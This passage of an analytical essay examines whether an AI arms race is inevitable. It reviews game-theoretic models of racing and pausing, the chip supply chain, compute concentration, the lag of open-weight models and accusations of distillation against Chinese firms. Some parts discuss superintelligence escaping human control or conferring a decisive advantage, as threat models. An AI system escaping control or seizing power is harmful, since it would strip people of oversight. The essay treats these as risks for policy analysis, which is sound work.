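The example also makes restraint look more attractive by assuming that a joint pause has no downside. In reality, a delay would postpone the absolute value that everyone would gain from medicines and economic growth. In the top row of the second table, both states get 0.5 by pausing and 0.125 by racing, so if delay reduced each state's payoff from pausing by more than 0.375, both would be better off racing and would have no dilemma to negotiate over. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless players earn more than two careful ones in every round, and joint caution is better only because of the risk that builds up over the whole race.

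### How much trust a trust game needs

A state in a trust game can have good reason to pause without being certain that its rival will. With W = 1 and C = 6, A gains 0.2 by pausing if B also pauses and loses 0.125 if B races. A should therefore pause if it thinks the chance of B racing is below 0.2 divided by 0.325, or about 62 per cent. If C is 8, that threshold rises to 94 per cent, but if C is 5, A should race once the chance passes 36 per cent. When C is near the bottom of the range, states could easily race by mistake.

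The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether suspicion of this sort could reinforce itself. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes this analysis, Schelling (1980) assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being surprised. He then adds a known probability that each side will attack irrationally or by accident. If it is 20 per cent for each, both still do best not to attack. Once it passes 50 per cent for either side, both attack, and at 80 per cent each they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

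Contrary to his initial intuition, Schelling found no gradual spiral between players who calculate. Either the basic probability that the other side will attack is high enough to justify attacking first, or fears about the other side's fears add nothing to it. A spiral appears only if people shoot because they are nervous, since each then grows more nervous on seeing the other's nerves. Real governments act on both calculation and nerves, so good information about each other probably matters as well as peaceful aims.

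Schelling also noticed that a side can gain by giving up some of its own ability to strike by surprise, or by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can do business only if both have one.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma makes good intentions hard to demonstrate. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade or colonies. British leaders saw that a stronger German fleet would endanger Britain, but often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

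Jervis argues that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with frontier AI, because a data centre that trains a model to find flaws in a country's own software looks much like one that trains a model to exploit flaws in a rival's, and the same model may do both.

He also thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought that if the Russians got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". In the worked example, their disagreement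 would be about W. Anything that makes losing less harmful, such as secure nuclear forces or a credible promise to share the benefits, lowers W and makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

Reassurance is also dangerous if a rival would prefer to race alone, because the rival will take advantage of a state that tries to win its trust. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances that they could satisfy. Jervis thinks this policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

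### When the states choose again and again

States rarely make a choice like this only once. The two states could play the prisoner's dilemma in the top row of the second table (W = 1, C = 2) every year, each pausing until the other races and then racing every year after that. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 that year, a gain of 0.2, but gets 0.125 instead of 0.5 in every later year, a yearly loss of 0.375. If each round has at least about a 35 per cent chance of leading to another, the expected losses outweigh the gain and both states do better to keep pausing.

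The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such strategies in two computer tournaments around 1980. He invited specialists to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments. It did well because it rewarded cooperation, punished defection at once, and went back to cooperating as soon as the other player did.

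But the pause can hold only if the players don't know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a defection in that one. If both know they will race in the final round, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply related reasoning to two AI firms and find that the threat of future racing can sustain restraint, though less easily if the firms can hide their progress for a while. A firm that cheats in secret builds a larger lead before its rival responds.

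Repeated play has a more basic weakness when applied to superintelligence, because there may be no next round if one state gains a decisive strategic advantage or a catastrophe destroys both. The 35 per cent calculation treats each year as a fresh start, which is reasonable for a small lead but wrong for a decisive one. Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones, which helps here because each side can check on the other before it has much to lose. Vinge's long series of profitable steps can help in the same way, because it gives rivals many chances to notice a breach and respond before anyone is far ahead.

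### Unequal beliefs and the unilateralist's curse

Now suppose the states disagree about C. A puts it at 10 and B at 2, with W = 1. A will pause whatever B does, and B will race whatever A does, so B races alone and exposes both to a 10 per cent risk. If A puts C at 6 instead, it would pause if B shared that estimate, but it knows B will race, so it races too and the risk rises to 15 per cent. In both cases B's lower estimate leads to a risk that both states bear, and A can prevent this only by changing B's estimate or B's payoffs.

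Additional rivals make a joint pause harder to keep. With five equal states and W = 1, each has a one in five chance of winning if they all pause, so each expects 0.2. A state that broke the pause alone would still get 0.9 − 0.1C. It would therefore be tempted to do so whenever C was below 7, rather than below 4 as with two states.

Even if every state cared only about the common good, one might still take a step that the others had judged harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each does so if it judges the step to be good on balance. Some will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it. Since one actor is enough, the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement. They imagine twenty countries that could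 each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases them. Their real examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

If N actors independently judge a harmful step, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the actors' errors are normally distributed and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one goes ahead rises to 29 per cent with two actors, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

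This is an argument for inevitability that doesn't depend on greed or fear of rivals, but it has limits. Only actors able to take the step count, so the effect would be considerably weaker for frontier AI if few actors could develop it. Governments that read the same research and consult the same experts will also tend to make the same mistakes. The danger then is that they all err together, and each additional government adds less risk than the formula implies.

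An actor who understands the curse can correct for it. If everyone else who could take a step has declined to, that is evidence against taking it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, each of four actors should go ahead only if the step looks good by at least one standard deviation of their errors. Actors could also share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have, but reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage.

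The same reasoning applies when any one actor can block a step instead of taking it. If a treaty to pause needed every signatory to ratify it, a single government that overestimated the harm from pausing could stop it from taking effect.

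## What formal models of AI competition find

The worked example had two equally capable states, a single choice and invented risks. Several groups of researchers have built models that relax one or more of these simplifications. The models help show what a government would have to believe about AI for racing to be its best choice, but they can't predict what a government will do.

### A race that nobody can leave

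Most later authors start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of a successful AI and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster.

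A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, determines how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is small, the teams are about equally able, and one can win by dropping its precautions. If µ is large, dropping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of ability.

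Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth the team's safety level times e. But its risk of disaster also rises by the same small amount when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level is µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

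Their formulas for this case and two others give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and teams that know they are level push each other to take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leading team is less careful the smaller its lead. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

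Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. In every version of the model, the risk is lower when teams are less hostile to each other. In the two-team race with public capabilities, halving e cuts it from 42 to 23 per cent.

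The model's weakest assumption is that no team can drop out. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In the worked example, this means that C is 0, far below the level at which either state would hold back. These simplifications are reasonable for measuring how dangerous a race would be, but because of them the model can't be used as evidence that a race would happen.

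### Racing on its own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model the United States and China as each choosing either to pursue superintelligence or to refrain. They adopt, without defending, two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to threaten the state that enters it with war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system.

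The argument about war starts from nuclear deterrence. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might hold off if it hadn't grasped what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. Washington might try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide so much construction and energy use. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

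They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they expect it to be more likely if progress is fast enough to give one state a decisive advantage, because there would be little time to develop new methods of control as the old ones stopped working. They add that losing control would also do more harm in that case, since an AI that could overwhelm every other army could also overwhelm the army of the state that built it.

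Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Racing adds to this danger because it requires speed and secrecy. Advocates of an American project want to protect democracy from a Chinese victory, and Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could end it too. This risk fits least well into a model whose players are states, because a president who expected to control the system might regard the concentration of power as a benefit.

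To show that the result is a trust game, the paper gives each state a payoff of 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table matches these payoffs only if the second state's payoff is listed first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so even very poor verification would be enough.

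But another of their examples points to a much stricter test. In it, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. By the same arithmetic, it would stop only if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. The risks of war and political collapse make the test easier to pass. If they raised the total danger of going ahead to 30 per cent, the United States would stop even with a 20 per cent chance of China building one.

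One objection is that governments don't hold the beliefs Katzke and Futerman attribute to them. Rendall and colleagues are just as worried about a race, but they expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

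Katzke and Futerman have a partial answer, which is that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to race towards it. But that government may still race towards better weapons and a larger economy, and reach superintelligence through the series of profitable steps Vinge described. A government can also believe that superintelligence would be valuable without believing that it would be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believed this, and also thought AI would be easy to control, could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if Katzke and Futerman were right about every risk.

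### How bad the danger has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple way to calculate when racing stops being the best choice. Two players each build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds it, both get 0. If only one does, it escapes control with probability p and both suffer doom; otherwise the builder wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Building alone is worse than a joint pause once p is greater than V/(V + D), where V is the gain from winning and D the loss from doom. This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the players are in a trust game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses.

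The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, because a joint pause in this model leaves the world as it is, with no winner or loser. A player deciding whether to break the pause therefore compares building with the status quo. Fear of losing still affects how sure each player must be that the other will pause.

The weakest assumption is that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the first matters. If the loser's system could also cause doom, a second builder would add danger, and at high values of p each player would pause even if the other didn't. A reader of the post objected separately that a leader might personally gain a great deal from winning quickly, for example by living to benefit from a cure for ageing. The post's author replied that most people in government don't take life extension into account, but that the heads of AI companies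 might.

The worked example took W (the winner's advantage) and C (the harm from a catastrophe) from a model by Roussel and colleagues, which also includes a gap in capability between the two states. One is a frontrunner and the other a laggard, and each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. As in the worked example, either state can still win after a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues describe four outcomes. In preemption, both states race. In harmony, both pause. In trust, each does what it expects the other to do. In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

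The outcome depends on how large C is. A further variable, σ, stands for technological uncertainty, and a high σ means that a lead in capability or speed counts for less. The formulas in their appendix give these ranges:

| Situation | Preemption | Trust or subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | Trust, 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
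| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | Trust, 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Clear frontrunner, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | Subversion, 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

The first two rows show the effect of reducing the winner's advantage. When the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize instead of nothing, equal states can agree to pause at about half the previous value of C.

In the bottom row the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It can pause and remain the likelier winner, but the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone, so it is tempted to race until C passes 3.6. Even so, harmony begins at a much lower C than between equals. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead provides a margin for safety, but only if the leader uses its lead to slow down and the laggard is frightened enough of losing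 control.

The 15 per cent figure deserves more doubt than any other part of the model. Roussel and colleagues call it an evidence-based estimate and cite surveys of AI researchers, but none of the results they cite is 15 per cent. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale, and that respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. They used their own judgement to settle on a figure among these. The surveys also cover the overall outcome of advanced AI, whereas the model requires an estimate of the extra risk a state takes by racing instead of pausing.

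The same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If the figure rises to 30 per cent, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C passes 0.6 instead of 1.6, but neither would pause against a racing rival until C passed about 21, up from 8.9. In the model, a more dangerous race is harder to refuse because the more reckless racer is also much faster.

Their treatment of uncertainty has a similar weakness. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that more of it favours a pause. But in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. A higher σ only makes the result depend more on luck, which reduces the reward for racing.

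The paper accepts that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argues that the perceived cost of losing control (C) is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government would put C at 1, 5 or 50. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence that the paper defends.

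*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also lose c when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust game if it is less than c.

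For example, if A is 100, B is 60 and x is 0.25, the dividing line is at c = 10. A shared cost equal to a tenth of the winner's payoff would be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. But no cost is high enough to stop a country from matching an accelerating rival, as in the worked example when a second racer added no risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

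### When rivals can respond

In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose their pace again each round until AGI arrives, with each round also bringing returns from ordinary progress in AI. If AGI is probably far off, these returns matter more than the final prize, and the threat that the other will accelerate permanently can keep each country at the baseline pace. This works only if the countries earn more when both go slowly than when both go fast, which is doubtful in an industry where newer models attract customers. A serious gap in the model is that the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is the same at either pace, so acceleration affects which country gets AGI first but not when it arrives, and two countries that slow down together gain no time.

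Time matters much more in the model by Fudenberg and Koh. They begin with pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a yearly risk of disaster, which typically grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's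 grows.

Suppose the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year (r = 0.15), α − β is 0.10 and g is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster, λ, is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms start on the threshold and pace together, their profits grow at 5 per cent a year, and the stream is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times their current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at 10 per cent a year, but a disaster could end them at any time, so the stream is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ). That is about 14.3 when λ is 0.02, 10 when it is 0.05 and 7.7 when it is 0.08. Joint pacing beats joint racing once λ passes 0.05.

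This calculation compares two joint outcomes but doesn't cover whether a firm would break away from either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that their pacing strategy is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and that racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. The pacing cutoff is again 0.05 here, because a firm that breaks away and races forever can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing. The racing cutoff depends on α itself, and is 0.10 if α is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

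Below 5 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing, and above 10 per cent, racing is no longer stable. Between those rates, both pacing and racing are stable. The firms would prefer to pace together, but if they are already racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone.

These firms would race even at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, which means about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. They would accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

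They reach a different result on positional value from Roussel and colleagues, in whose model restraint is harder when winning matters more. Here, as β rises towards α, so that each firm's gains come mostly at the other's expense, the pacing cutoff falls and restraint becomes easier. A firm that speeds up gets no head start, because its rival sees this at once and speeds up too, and neither gains much when they race level.

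A firm that cheats regains its head start if it can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. With α at 0.2 and a hazard of 6 per cent, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about two years. At 5.5 per cent the limit is about one year, and at 5 per cent any delay is too long. Stronger rivalry now makes pacing harder to sustain. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the limit at 6 per cent falls from about two years to one. Once the hazard reaches the racing cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing with any delay. The firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

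This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams have no agreement to protect, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking fewer safety precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are trying to maintain mutual restraint, and they can't punish a breach they don't see. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

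If the firms have already passed the safety threshold, stopping is less attractive, because in this model existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 8 per cent, two evenly matched firms would rather wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about two years and three months, but would keep racing if it takes longer. A long-running race may therefore be harder to stop than a new one, even though the danger is greater.

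The model's weakest assumption is that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Nobody can measure it, and two firms could sincerely disagree about whether they had crossed it. The model also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If firms that slowed down moved some of their researchers to safety work, g would rise and pacing would become easier. With g at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent.

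### Why somebody usually still builds it

In each of these models that allows the players to hold back, racing is no longer the best response to everything the rival might do once the danger passes some level. As in the worked example, premise 3 of the inevitability argument holds at most for rivals who think the danger is small compared with the prize. Another RAND model, in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), fits this pattern. Root found that risks that accumulate along the way could create the conditions for cooperation.

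The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them assume rational players who share the same estimates of the risks and payoffs. If a catastrophe would harm all the players badly enough, such a model will almost always include conditions under which restraint is in their interest. Nobody has measured whether the United States and China meet those conditions.

Most of the models also assume a large part of what the inevitability argument is meant to prove. In Armstrong's model, one of the teams always builds the AI, and Abraham and colleagues stipulate that exactly one country will develop AGI. In Roussel's, states can pause and still win, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms keep advancing forever at the speed of safety research. Only the LessWrong post and Katzke and Futerman include an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. The other models are about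 whether rivals must race, and they support pacing or a temporary moratorium better than a permanent ban, under which each side would also lose the technology's absolute value.

The model by Roussel and colleagues also leaves out much of politics. They point out that a government facing an election every few years may choose what helps it now over what would serve the country later. The model also ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might carry on and build a second, equally dangerous system. They justify including only two players by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and expect that more players would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases.

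## How many actors could build the most advanced systems

Most formal models of AI competition have two players, which is close to the truth for states today. According to a dashboard that Dror Poleg compiles from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. More companies than states can build such models. But governments can stop companies, so the number of states matters more to premise 2 of the inevitability argument, that several rivals could build advanced AI.

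### What a developer needs

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, money, skilled people and algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into a capable model.

China has plenty of electricity and buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. These totals cover all data centres, not only those for AI.

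Most countries cannot afford to build the most advanced AI systems. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one large Chinese AI data centre cost $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs dont use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

Algorithms and people cross borders more easily than data centres do, but expertise takes time to build. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips from Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to chips from the American company Nvidia. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's.

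### The chip supply chain

Chips are the hardest input to obtain, because a few companies dominate several steps in making them.

The first step is design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the leading American AI chips. Using data from about 2021, Lin found in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that American firms had 96 per cent of the market for chip-design software. She still thinks design would be hard to monopolise, because software is easier to transfer than machinery and many countries, including China, already design chips.

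The factory then needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) kind needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips, and each costs around $150 million. Other machines add thin films to the wafer or etch the pattern into it. In Lin's data, American companies made over 90 per cent of several kinds of film-depositing machine, and two Japanese companies made 96 per cent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material.

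The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the dies. TSMC then packages the dies and memory into a finished chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck for AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Memory has been the bottleneck since, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. The three memory makers are effectively sold out, so even a very rich newcomer would have to outbid existing customers or wait for new factories.

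No country controls every step of making advanced chips, but the United States and its partners together control the most advanced version of nearly every step. Four of those partners, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, are not leading builders of frontier AI, but each could make it much harder for others to build it. The small number of factories also makes chips easier to count, which would help in checking compliance with an agreement.

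China is building its own supply chain from less advanced equipment. Epoch AI expects China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, to have no access to EUV machines before 2030, and therefore to fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Memory is a tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

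Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay near 1 per cent through 2028. Half of Huawei's chips this year are designed for one stage of running finished models, so they may be less useful for training new ones.

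Some chips have gotten past the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND equates these to about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

### Who has the compute

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent.

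The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, though the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's compute, the world total is about 20 million. Adding her central estimate would then raise China's share from about 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

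The largest single sites show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw, and then estimated how many chips that power would run. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

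According to Epoch AI, the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. China's Horinger site is about that size, which puts it a little over two years behind. But China can already do whatever that much compute makes possible.

Companies in the United States can develop frontier AI without owning a data centre. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, and other firms could do the same if they had the money and staff. A voluntary pause by a few companies is therefore fragile, because other firms could continue development.

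### How far behind the followers are

Measurements put Chinese models months behind, though one might expect a lag of years from compute alone. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and run the models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds, for each major open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same score in September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to score as high as it did.

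Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity, which has more obvious military value than most of what these indices test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from developers training models to do well on known tests.

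All these figures compare only released models, so a laboratory with a stronger unreleased model is further ahead than they show. Both American and Chinese companies may have such models.

Chinese companies are only a short time behind despite having so little compute, partly because American companies use much of theirs to serve customers and do other work besides training frontier models. Chinese companies also have smuggled and rented chips. The rest of the explanation must be how well they use their compute and how much they learn from the leaders.

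### How capability spreads

Once a published paper explains a better way to train a model, every developer with enough chips can try it. Leading companies now keep many of their methods private, but other developers can sometimes reproduce a result just from knowing that somebody achieved it.

Because Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, a country that could never have trained it can run and adapt it, and Moonshot, its developer, can't recall the copies. Open weights greatly increase the number of states with access to near-frontier AI, but downloading a model doesn't give a state the means to train its successor.

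Theft could spread capability faster than either. A thief who copied a leading developer's model weights would immediately have the model and need only the chips to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security as low, which suggests that the best-resourced states could steal the weights.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects its ordinary answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's skill without its developer having to repeat all the experiments behind that skill. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

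### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In February 2026, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint cybersecurity advisory from three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies reached those models through grey-market intermediaries that hid the users' identities. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

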